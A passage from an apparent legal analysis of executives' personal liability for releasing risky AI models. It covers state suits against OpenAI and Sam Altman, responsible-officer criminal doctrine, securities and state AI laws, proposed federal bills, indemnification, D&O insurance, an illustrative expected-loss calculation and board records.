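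Such penalties add up quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* cites New Mexico's case against Meta, in which a jury found 75,000 violations. At that state's maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty came to $375 million. The same number of violations would cost $750 million at Florida's maximum, so it matters to Altman whether the court counts any of them against him. Florida courts require an individual to have taken a direct part in the unfair or deceptive practice, so the state would have to connect him to particular marketing claims or product decisions.

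Altman may be dismissed from the case before a judge considers any of this. In its filings, OpenAI reserved his right to argue that Florida courts have no power over him because he lives in California. Florida precedent gives him a good argument. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), a woman sued the Texas-based chief executive of the company behind 7-Eleven over an attack at a Florida store. The Florida Supreme Court held that his corporate decisions in Texas did not allow her to sue him in Florida, but it noted that she had not accused him of fraud or other intentional misconduct. Florida accuses Altman of both, so the fraud count may do more to keep him in the case than to increase what OpenAI pays. The Raines do not face this problem because they sued him in California.

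OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, but a judge there sent it back, as Dickerson reported in September in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). Two weeks later, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. The state says it only has to show that it will probably win, not that waiting for a trial would cause irreparable harm, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

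Soon after the filing, FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reported that the judge had not yet decided. Separately, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026 over ChatGPT's alleged role in the university shooting.

### Character.AI's founders and a suit without executives

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case of this kind in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

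In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech, and she allowed product liability claims over the app's design. The founders had argued that the Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, on undisclosed terms. The case shows that founders may have to defend such a suit for more than a year, but it does not establish that they were liable.

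Four nonprofit groups sued in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, to block further AI development. They named Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants, but no executives, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The groups do quote executives' warnings about catastrophe as evidence that the companies know the danger. One example is a 2025 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there was a 25 percent chance of AI leading to disastrous outcomes.

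Leaving out the executives makes sense because the groups want a court order rather than compensation, and only the companies can stop training models. It also avoids arguments about who personally did what. If the groups won, an injunction against the companies would normally also bind officers who knew about it, and an officer who launched a forbidden training run could be in contempt of court.

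### When a senior position is enough for a conviction

Criminal law usually requires proof that the defendant personally committed a crime or helped someone else commit one. The responsible corporate officer doctrine is a rare exception that lets courts convict an executive of certain offenses because she had the authority to prevent a violation and did not.

The main case is *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about unsanitary conditions at the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors found rodents at Acme's Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and more signs of them in 1972. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, arguing that he had delegated sanitation to dependable people and could have done nothing more constructive.

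The jury convicted Park, the judge fined him $250 in total, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It was enough that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. Prosecutors did not have to show that he knew about the Baltimore rodents or intended to sell contaminated food. The Court recognized one important defense, that the executive was powerless to prevent the violation. Park had trouble using it because he already had warning, from the Philadelphia problem, that his system for keeping warehouses clean was not working.

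The fine was small, but the offense can also carry prison time. Two executives of an Iowa egg producer, Jack and Peter DeCoster, pleaded guilty under the same statute after a salmonella outbreak in 2010. A judge sentenced each to three months in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

Under the doctrine, an executive can be held responsible when her company violates a statute that makes its conduct criminal without proof of intent. The chief executive in the invented case seems to fit because she had the authority to delay the release and had been warned, but the doctrine does not itself make the release a crime. Courts have mostly applied it to laws that protect public health, such as those on food, drugs and pollution. Congress has passed no equivalent law against releasing a dangerous general-purpose model.

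The FDA regulates some diagnostic software as a medical device, so an executive who let a model sold for a medical purpose reach hospitals in violation of the device rules could face a charge like Park's. The same company's general chatbot might fall entirely outside the statute, even if it were more dangerous.

### The conviction of Don Blankenship

Shareholders accused Massey Energy's chief executive, Don Blankenship, of flouting mine safety laws before the 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine. Federal prosecutors also brought criminal charges against him over the mine, and in December 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to willfully violate mine safety standards. The judge sentenced him to a year in prison and a $250,000 fine, the most the law allowed.

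Unlike in Park's case, prosecutors had to prove that Blankenship acted willfully. They showed that he received daily reports of safety violations at the mine and kept pressing managers for more coal. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017, agreeing that reckless disregard for whether the company was obeying the standards could count as willfulness. Blankenship has always maintained his innocence. He later challenged the conviction, arguing that prosecutors had withheld evidence, but the same court rejected that challenge in 2021.

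Blankenship's conviction, often called a landmark, was for a misdemeanor, and the jury did not find that he caused the explosion that killed 29 people at his mine. The jury acquitted him of the more serious charges, which alleged that he misled investors with false statements about safety. Those charges exposed the chief executive to a much longer sentence than the charge of running the mine unsafely did.

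Prosecutors also had advantages that they would lack in an AI case. Congress had made willful violations of mine safety standards a crime, and inspectors had recorded hundreds of violations at the mine. Prosecutors did not have to persuade a jury that the standards were sensible. A prosecutor examining the hypothetical release would find internal test results and a framework that the developer wrote for itself.

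### Signing the prospectus

Executives face a much stricter rule about what they tell investors when their company goes public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, was materially false or misleading when it took effect. They can sue the company, its directors and everyone who signed the filing. The statute requires signatures from the chief executive, the finance chief, the principal accounting officer and a majority of the board.

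Investors don't have to show that anyone lied or was careless. If the statement was wrong, the company has almost no defense. An individual can avoid liability by proving that she investigated reasonably and then believed the statement on good grounds. Her investigation must be as careful as a prudent person's would be in managing their own property. She can rely more heavily on parts prepared by an outside expert, such as audited accounts, if she had no reason to doubt them.

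The burden of proof is therefore on the executive, whereas the business judgment rule puts it on the shareholder who is suing. A 1968 case about BarChris, a company that built bowling alleys, shows how demanding this burden can be. One outside director had joined the board about a month before the offering. He asked other directors about the company, received reassuring answers and did little to check them. The judge held that this was not a reasonable investigation. The company's two founders, who had limited education and may not have understood the prospectus, were also liable because they had signed it.

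This law became important to Anthropic when it went public in November 2026. Suppose such a company's prospectus says that it releases no model until the model has passed the tests in its safety framework. If staff had been skipping some of those tests, investors could sue once the news lowered the share price. Someone who bought at $83 and sold at $50 could claim up to $33 a share, less any part of the fall that the defendants prove had another cause.

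A director who had asked only whether the safety program was going well would be in a similar position to the new director at BarChris. One who had asked for the test records of the last three releases and compared them with the framework would have a real defense. Most directors couldn't check the tests themselves, but they could question the outside evaluator who ran them. An evaluator's report counts as an expert's part of the filing only if the company names the evaluator as an expert and files the evaluator's written consent, which also exposes the evaluator to liability.

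Companies commonly try to reduce the risk by writing that they "believe" their safeguards are effective. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that an honest opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about its basis. If the head of safety had told the chief executive the week before that the safeguards did not work, saying that the company believed in them would be a poor defense. Congress excluded initial public offerings from the statutory protection for forward-looking statements, so a promise about future testing gets less protection in a company's first prospectus than in its later reports.

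Section 11 covers only what the company told investors in its filing, judged as of the day the filing took effect, so a reckless release six months later does not make an earlier statement false. Investors also cannot sue under it more than three years after the offering. Other securities laws cover false statements made after the filing took effect, but private investors suing under the main one must prove that the defendant intended to deceive them or was extremely reckless.

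OpenAI's executives do not face this liability while the company remains private. Executives who signed SpaceX's filing for its listing in June 2026 do, although the company's listing terms would send many shareholder disputes to arbitration.

### State frontier laws penalize the company

Among state laws, California's SB 53 comes closest to regulating the decision in the invented case. A large frontier developer that breaks its own published framework, fails to report a serious incident or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk may owe up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the statute sets no penalty for the executive who made the decision.

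New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The state's attorney general enforces the act, and it gives injured people no right to sue.

These sums are small for companies that raise tens of billions of dollars. A violation can also affect a chief executive personally, even if the penalties alone might reasonably lead her to conclude that an on-time launch was worth more. Under Delaware law, knowingly causing the company to break a statute is bad faith. In a negligence case, breaking a safety law can also be evidence of carelessness, a theory called negligence per se. Four of the eight cases described in the request to coordinate the ChatGPT suits include negligence per se claims based on other laws.

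It is unclear whether the patient's family could do the same with SB 53, because they would have to persuade a court that the legislature meant the statute to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. One patient's death may fall outside that purpose, though an attack that closed dozens of hospitals would fit it better.

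### Criminal penalties proposed in Congress

The clearest attempt to hold executives liable is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced by October 1, 2026 (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That law generally requires that a person knowingly or intentionally accessed a computer or caused damage, which is hard to prove when an AI agent breaks into a system without anyone telling it to.

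The trade publication MeriTalk describes how the bill would fill this gap. Someone who knowingly runs an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and the states' attorneys general could also go to court to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offenses.

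In the invented case, test results close to a hacking danger level would give the developer "reason to know". The outcome of the trial would then depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, and the head of safety's request would be important evidence. Negligence law uses a similar test, but here the developer could be convicted of a crime. Critics could fairly object that people should be able to tell in advance whether they are committing a crime, and that nobody has yet settled which safeguards are reasonable for an AI agent.

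Murphy says the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop AI responsibly "or face prison time". MeriTalk describes liability for developers and operators, which will usually be companies. An executive could go to prison only if the final definitions covered her or if prosecutors proved that she took part in the company's offense. Murphy's statement is therefore better evidence of the sponsors' aims than of how a court would apply the bill.

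Representative Ro Khanna's proposed Human Control Over AI Act is more explicit about individuals. It would impose criminal penalties on AI company employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable technical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It could apply to an engineer who switched off a filter on the chief executive's orders. As the firm describes it, the act would apply to the chief executive only if her order counted as deploying the system or disabling the safeguard.

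Most other federal proposals focus on the company or the model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. The department could do so only if the model threatened, in the near future, harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, and the threat came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the developer's loss of control over the model. The FRONTIER Act, which has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order against a developer without first going to a judge.

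Senate leaders have also discussed imposing a "duty of care" on AI companies, in talks involving Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Companies would have to satisfy the government, unlike under the duties of the same name in company law and negligence law. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that, under the proposal, the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable, and its report mentioned no penalties for individuals.

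The negotiators were also considering a provision to stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. If that provision covered SB 53, a developer could break its published framework without violating state law. A shareholder trying to prove that directors knowingly approved an illegal release would then have to show that the release broke a federal rule instead. If the provision also blocked ordinary negligence suits, the patient's family would lose their only way to hold the chief executive personally liable.

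None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final bill would contain, or on whether it should override state laws. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, but President Trump opposes new restrictions on the industry and could veto them. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so Hawley and Murphy would have to reintroduce theirs.

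## Who pays when an executive is found liable

Suppose the patient's family wins $20 million from the chief executive in the invented case. She would ask the company to pay, and it probably could. If a shareholder wins the same sum on the company's behalf, the company can't pay it for her, because it would be paying itself, so she would turn to an insurer. In both cases she may pay nothing herself, which would undermine the second premise of the case for personal liability, that the loss falls on the executive.

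### When the company can pay

Section 145 of Delaware's corporation statute, reproduced in Justia's *2023 Delaware Code* (2023), limits when a company may indemnify an executive. When outsiders sue, the company may cover her legal costs, settlements, judgments and even fines if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed that her conduct served the company's interests, or at least did not oppose them. In a criminal case, she must also have had no reasonable cause to think she was breaking the law. Losing the case does not by itself mean she fails this test. Careless people usually act in good faith, so a chief executive whom a jury considers careless can still recover the whole sum from the company.

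If the executive is still in office, the directors who are not parties to the suit usually decide whether she met the test. They can also leave the decision to a committee, independent lawyers or the shareholders. Colleagues who supported the release are unlikely to conclude that she acted in bad faith.

In a derivative suit, the company may cover only an executive's legal costs. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145* explains that the company has no power to indemnify her for a judgment, and lawyers generally read the statute as barring indemnification for settlements too. If the court holds her liable to the company, she can't recover her legal costs either unless a judge decides that she fairly deserves them.

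The company must reimburse the legal costs of a director or officer who succeeds "on the merits or otherwise", which can include having the claims settled at the company's expense. In 1996, a federal appeals court applied this rule to Norton Waltuch, a commodities firm's chief metals trader. His employer had paid $35 million to settle suits over alleged manipulation of the silver market, and he had contributed nothing. The court held that he had succeeded, so the firm owed him about $1.2 million in legal fees. But it also held that a company's charter can't promise indemnification to someone who acted in bad faith. A director who loses an oversight claim therefore gets neither exculpation nor indemnification, because the plaintiff had to prove bad faith to win.

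This right to reimbursement has covered fewer officers since a 2020 amendment (Skadden, 2021). As with exculpation, a head of safety may not qualify. A company can promise more than the statute requires, and can extend protection to employees and agents (Reed Smith, *Indemnification and advancement*, 2020). A head of safety would be sensible to get that promise in writing before she takes the job.

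Most people could not afford to pay for years of litigation and wait for reimbursement, so the company may advance legal costs as they arise. A current director or officer must first promise to repay the money if she is later found not to be entitled to it. Many companies require these advances in their bylaws or in contracts with executives. Massey Energy's new owner stopped paying Don Blankenship's lawyers after prosecutors charged him over mine safety, and in 2015 the Court of Chancery ordered it to resume. The judge did not have to decide whether he was guilty, because advancement is meant to pay for a defense before anyone knows the result.

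Once the disputed conduct has happened, a company can't cancel an executive's right to indemnification or defense costs under its charter or bylaws, unless the provision already allowed it to. A company whose new board objected to a release might therefore have to pay for the former chief executive's defense while suing her.

### What insurance adds

Section 145 also lets a company buy insurance against losses it could not indemnify. A typical D&O policy has three parts. Side A pays executives directly when the company can't or won't, for example because it is bankrupt or the loss is a derivative settlement. Side B reimburses the company for indemnifying them. Side C covers the company's own liability, mainly in suits by investors. The three often share one limit, and legal fees count toward it, so the company's own claims can use up money an executive was relying on. Many companies buy extra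 Side A cover for this reason.

Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, crime and illegal personal profit, but often only after a final court decision has established them. They also tend to exclude fines and penalties, and claims arising from problems that the executive knew about when the company applied for coverage. If the chief executive saw the test results and then signed an application stating that she knew of nothing likely to lead to a claim, the insurer might refuse to pay.

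*RSUI v. Murdock* (2021) shows that insurance can cover even fraud. David Murdock, the chief executive of Dole Food, bought out the company's other shareholders in 2013. After a trial, a judge found that he and Dole's president, Michael Carter, had breached their duty of loyalty through intentional and fraudulent acts, according to Carlton Fields' *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Insurability of Fraud and Larger Settlement Allocation Rule*. The defendants settled before final judgment, and RSUI, whose policy paid only after other policies ran out, refused to contribute.

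The Delaware Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the insurer RSUI. Shearman & Sterling's *Delaware Supreme Court Finds D&O Coverage Applies To Fraudulent Conduct* reports that RSUI had to pay more than $12 million, its full policy limit plus interest. The court held that Delaware's public policy does not bar insurance for losses from fraud, and that the fraud exclusion did not apply without a final decision. RSUI also could not reduce its share by assigning part of the loss to uninsured claims, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Courts Issue Series of Pro-Policyholder D&O Insurance Decisions* (2021).

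The ruling matters to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are Delaware companies based in California. California's insurance code forbids coverage for willful acts, but Snell & Wilmer explain that the court applied Delaware law even though Dole had its headquarters and executives in California and had bought the policy there. A California court might apply California law instead.

Executives with the most damaging facts against them have the strongest reason to settle, because a final finding of fraud could end their insurance coverage. Shareholders who sue have a similar reason, since the same finding could eliminate the insurance money they would have received. A settlement ends the case without a judgment on what the executive did.

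The table gives the usual position for a Delaware company. Individual policies vary.

| Loss | Can the company pay? | Can D&O insurance pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense costs | Usually, in advance | Yes |
| Judgment for an injured person | Yes, if she acted in good faith | Often not, because of a bodily injury exclusion |
| Settlement of a derivative suit | Generally not | Yes |
| Final judgment for fraud | No | Usually not |
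| Criminal fine | Only if she acted in good faith and had no reason to think she was breaking the law | Usually not |

### How often directors pay from their own pockets

In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), law professors Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner counted 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of US public companies had paid with their own money. Outside directors sit on the board but do not work for the company. The best-known cases were Enron, where ten directors paid $13 million, and WorldCom, where 12 paid about $25 million. Both companies had gone bankrupt after enormous frauds, with losses far beyond their insurance.

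Even the Trans Union directors, whose case caused alarm in 1985, personally paid little of their $23.5 million settlement. Insurance covered about $10 million, and the group that had bought the company paid nearly all the rest.

The count predates the oversight cases of the last decade, but later settlements give directors little reason to worry. Insurers funded the $237.5 million settlement over Boeing's 737 MAX crashes. The $190 million settlement with Meta's directors was owed to Meta, so it had to come from insurers, the defendants or both. If Mark Zuckerberg had paid all of it himself, it would have taken less than a thousandth of his fortune.

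Plaintiffs and regulators more often accuse officers of deliberate wrongdoing, and founders own enough to be worth pursuing. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settles with an individual, it usually requires that person not to accept indemnification or insurance for the civil penalty. The SEC also considers it against public policy for a company to indemnify its executives for a misleading prospectus. The people who signed Anthropic's prospectus therefore have more reason to rely on insurance than on the company's promise to indemnify them.

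### What insurers are doing about AI

So far, insurers have made their clearest changes to general liability policies, which cover a business when its work injures someone. New standard forms that took effect in January 2026 exclude injury and property damage arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for such policies in 49 states by mid-2026.

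These exclusions could affect the chief executive even if her D&O policy has none. D&O policies usually exclude bodily injury, so she might seek cover under the company's general liability policy when the patient's family sues. That policy normally covers executives for their work, but the new forms would remove the cover for a death caused by a model. She would then depend entirely on the company's indemnity.

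Three large insurers, AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American, have asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from corporate liability policies, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, although AIG had no immediate plans to use the exclusion. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* expects exclusions to spread to directors and officers (D&O) policies, possibly including one for breaches of a company's own AI governance policies. That exclusion would remove cover when a developer ignores its safety framework. Berkley's proposed wording would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A D&O policy with that wording would be nearly worthless to a frontier developer, so its executives would probably refuse it or demand separate cover.

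Bloomberg Law's article treats older exclusions that insurers could apply to AI as the bigger concern for now. An exclusion of claims "for" bodily injury would probably remove coverage only for the claim by the patient's family. An exclusion of claims "arising out of" bodily injury might also remove coverage for a shareholder's suit over the settlement with the family, and the company can't pay that loss in the insurer's place.

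Buying another AI company can also leave a gap in directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance. D&O policies generally cover claims made while the policy is in force. After a takeover, one policy typically covers the target's earlier conduct and another covers its later conduct. David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, warns in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) that a claim about conduct both before and after the closing date can fall outside both policies. A suit accusing xAI's executives of ignoring the same danger before and after SpaceX bought the company could go uncovered in this way, unless their policies assign such claims to one insurer.

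Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company also disclosed rising costs for directors and officers (D&O) insurance and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance did not fully cover. Any company preparing to go public needs more D&O cover, so the rising costs do not prove that insurers fear AI. The prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, but technology companies often give these to customers, so the disclosure doesn't establish what Anthropic has promised its executives.

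OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering using investors' money to insure itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the Financial Times. Although that money would protect the company, an executive's indemnity depends on the company's ability to pay, so a company with little insurance gives her weaker protection in a very large disaster.

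Delaware also allows a company to cover its executives through a captive, an insurance company that it owns. The captive can pay a derivative settlement that the company could not pay directly. It may not cover fraud or knowing lawbreaking that a court has established in a final ruling. An independent administrator or someone else whom section 145 permits must approve payments for current directors and officers. When shareholders are entitled to notice of a derivative settlement, the notice must disclose the proposed payment. The arrangement comes close to letting the company compensate itself with its own money, which seems to weaken the ban on indemnifying derivative settlements.

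### Whether insurers make executives more careful

An insurer that expects to pay for reckless releases has a reason to discourage them. It could charge careless developers more, inspect their testing or refuse to insure them. If insurers did this well, executives might behave more carefully even if they never paid damages themselves.

Tom Baker and Sean Griffith tested that idea by interviewing people throughout the D&O insurance business. In *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007) and a later book, *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), they reported that insurers did almost nothing to monitor companies after selling them a policy. Underwriters asked about governance, and even about the character of senior managers, when they set prices, but the price differences were too small to matter much to a large company. Insurers competed for business, and a client that disliked inspection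 could buy coverage elsewhere.

Help Net Security reports that underwriters of AI risks now request evaluation results, records of human oversight and model cards, which describe how a model performs and where it fails. An underwriter who understood these documents could charge more to insure a model with weak safeguards. AI Central suggests that insurers could regulate AI faster than any government.

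That seems optimistic. Reading evaluation results once a year is a weaker check than examining a model the week before its release, and general insurers have few people who could judge whether two more weeks of tests were worthwhile. Insurers can also protect themselves more easily by denying claims. Halbreich warns that a company's answers to its insurer can become warranties, promises that let the insurer deny a claim if they prove untrue. If the developer in the invented case had told its insurer that it always completed safety testing before release, the insurer could use the head of safety's request as evidence against coverage. The developer might respond by testing more thoroughly, but it would be easier to give the insurer a vaguer answer.

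### An expected-loss calculation

Suppose the chief executive can release a model now or wait a month for more tests. The numbers below are invented, and each probability is the extra risk from releasing early.

- There is a 5 percent chance that someone sues her over the release.
- A suit has a 30 percent chance of surviving a motion to dismiss.
- If it survives, she settles for $100 million.
- The company and its insurers pay 98 percent of that, leaving her with 2 percent.

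Her expected loss is 0.05 × 0.30 × $100 million × 0.02, or $30,000. She owns $500 million of the company's shares. Releasing a month earlier raises their value by 0.2 percent, or $1 million, which is more than 30 times her expected loss.

The assumed gain is reasonable for a large developer. For a company worth $1 trillion, 0.2 percent is $2 billion. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so $2 billion is about 11 days of its revenue.

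This result depends mostly on the share of damages she pays herself. Her expected loss would be $600,000 if a suit were certain and $100,000 if every suit survived dismissal, and neither is enough to make waiting the better choice. Without insurance or indemnification, it would be $1.5 million, and she would do better to wait. The two choices break even when she has to pay about 67 percent of the damages herself. On these numbers, a new doctrine that made suits much easier to bring would affect her decision less than a rule that made her pay most of the damages.

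The calculation treats the inputs as independent, although a real disaster would change several at once. If the harm bankrupted the developer, a trustee could sue her, the company's indemnity would be worth little and the insurance might run out. If there is a further 0.1 percent chance of this, an 80 percent chance that the resulting suit succeeds, and she then loses 90 percent of the $100 million she owns outside the company, her expected loss rises by $72,000, which is more than twice the ordinary expected loss. The increase is still small compared with the gain, partly because her shares would already be worthless and a court can't take more than she has left.

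Insurance can pay an executive's lawyers in a criminal case, but she must serve any sentence herself, and insurance can't restore her job or reputation. The next calculation values these losses at what she would pay to avoid them.

| Cost to her | Chance | Size | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured damages, from above | | | $102,000 |
| A year in prison | 0.1% | $50 million | $50,000 |
| Loss of office | 2% | $40 million | $800,000 |
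| Lasting damage to her reputation | 3% | $20 million | $600,000 |
| Total | | | $1,552,000 |

She now does better to wait. The risk of prison matters little because a conviction is so unlikely, but it would cancel out the whole gain from releasing early for an executive who would give up $1 billion to avoid a year in prison. Loss of office is the largest cost, and the result now depends mainly on how likely it is. If the chance of dismissal fell below about 0.6 percent, she would again do better to release early. The chance could easily be that low for a founder who controls most of the votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta.

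A board can dismiss a chief executive without a court ruling, and it may also dismiss one for delaying a release. If her board were just as likely to fire her for losing customers to a rival during the extra month, the $800,000 would no longer affect her decision, and she would release the model early.

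## How a release decision is recorded and how courts read the record

In the hypothetical case, a judge reviewing the release will have to reconstruct a 40-minute meeting years later. The attendees will have forgotten much of it, and most will have a reason to remember it favorably, so the judge will rely heavily on documents. The documents she can read depend on who is suing and how far the case has gone.

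| Stage of a shareholder's suit | What the shareholder can use |
|---|---|
| Before suing | Documents the company must produce under section 220, and public information |
| Complaint and motion to dismiss | The same |
| Discovery, when the parties exchange evidence | Emails, chat messages, drafts, test logs and sworn testimony |
| Trial | The parts of that evidence that the judge admits |

The patient's family has no right to inspect documents before suing, but it has to establish less at the start of its negligence case than a shareholder does. The family may therefore see the chief executive's messages while a shareholder is still relying on board minutes.

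### What goes into the minutes

Minutes are the official record of a board or committee meeting. The corporate secretary usually drafts them from notes, and the directors correct and approve them later. Board papers are the reports and slides that directors receive for the meeting.

Sidley's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don't Match* (2026) explains that minutes aren't meant to be transcripts because a board acts by majority, and one director's remark may have influenced nobody else. Minutes that show the directors received a report, discussed it and reached a decision support the presumption that they were informed and acted in good faith. A record this short can be honest, but it gives a reader little idea of how good the discussion was.

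*ATG Capital Opportunities Fund v. Lane*, which the Court of Chancery decided on August 28, 2026, shows how far minutes can differ from what people said. An investor tried to replace the whole board of a public company, and the directors rejected its nominations. According to the minutes of one meeting, they adopted a defensive measure to protect stockholders. In an AI-generated transcript of the same meeting, the chairman called the measure "necessary in order for the board to remain in its position." Both sides submitted the transcripts as joint exhibits, and nothing in the opinion suggests anyone disputed their accuracy. The investor won its challenge to the rejection. The court cited the transcripts when it assessed the directors' motives, though they did not decide the case.

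Sidley warns that recording every remark could discourage candid debate, and that a question asked as devil's advocate might look like a firm belief years later. This is a fair concern for a release meeting, where somebody ought to ask what happens if the model is worse than the tests suggest. But if the transcript in the ATG case was accurate, the minutes left out an important reason. An AI developer whose staff transcribe meetings automatically may be creating a second record of every release decision, alongside the minutes, without having chosen to.

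### What shareholders can see before they sue

Section 220 lets a shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, inspect a company's books and records. Until 2025 the statute did not define "books and records". Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) describes how Delaware courts steadily extended inspection from board minutes to emails and text messages. Under a 2019 decision involving the software company Palantir, shareholders could obtain emails if the formal documents were not enough for their purpose, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Significantly Narrows Scope of Stockholder Inspection of Corporate Books and Records* (2025).

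Morris James' *Scarantino v. The Trade Desk, Inc* (2026) points out that emails remained the exception even then. But companies disliked the disputes over them, which could take months and come to resemble full discovery, according to Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026).

The legislature narrowed the right in March 2025. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the new law on February 27, 2026, according to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Corporate Law 2025 Year in Review*. The statute now lists the documents that count as books and records. Three entries matter most for a release decision:

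- minutes of board and committee meetings
- records of any action the board or a committee took
- materials that directors received in connection with those actions

The list also includes the charter, recent financial statements and questionnaires about directors' independence. It does not cover emails, chat messages or reports that only officers saw.

A judge can order a company to produce records beyond the list in two situations. If the company has no minutes, the judge can order their functional equivalent, which might be emails in which the directors discussed the decision. Otherwise, the shareholder must show a compelling need for specific records and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary and essential. Under the old law, the shareholder only had to show that this was more likely than not (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Recent Updates on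 Section 220 Demands*, 2025).

Formal minutes can therefore prevent a shareholder from getting emails, even if the minutes contain little. A company that keeps minutes of every board meeting has the documents on the list, so the shareholder can't ask for emails as a substitute and has to meet the harder test.

Magistrates, judicial officers whose decisions a Chancery judge can review, have issued several of the early rulings. *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026) describes one report in which a magistrate derived the meaning of "compelling need" from cases about lawyers' confidential working papers, which courts rarely order anyone to hand over. In *Mendoza v. Distributed Creation*, a shareholder in a private company established two proper purposes for examining an acquisition. Apart from financial statements that the company had volunteered, he got little more than a current table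 of share ownership and a few board-level documents. According to Sidley, he could not get a record merely because it would assist his analysis.

Shareholders have had some successes too. A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* reports that in December 2025, in the first decision under the amended statute, a magistrate ordered an inspection after the company failed to appear. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets Senate Bill 21's Amended Books and Records* reports that the court refused to limit the shareholder to core board materials because that would have rewarded the company for refusing to cooperate. In 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court held 3-2 that a shareholder may use evidence that emerged after the demand (Rosenello and Brown 2026, *The Delaware Supreme Court Issues a 3-2 Split Decision*). That could help a shareholder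 if an engineer spoke to a journalist about a rushed release while the company was still resisting inspection.

Suppose the chief executive in the invented case decided without the board, and the head of safety had emailed her to ask for two more weeks. A shareholder who used section 220 would probably receive minutes that don't mention the release, and would not see the email. If the head of safety had sent the request to a board committee before it voted, the shareholder could read it. The amendments therefore give a secretive chief executive another reason to keep test results from the board.

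### What judges infer from silence

Keeping results from the board carries a risk for the directors, because a judge may treat a gap in the minutes as evidence that the board had no reporting system. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) notes that judges will not assume this just because something went wrong. A shareholder who sues therefore needs more specific evidence, such as a gap in the minutes.

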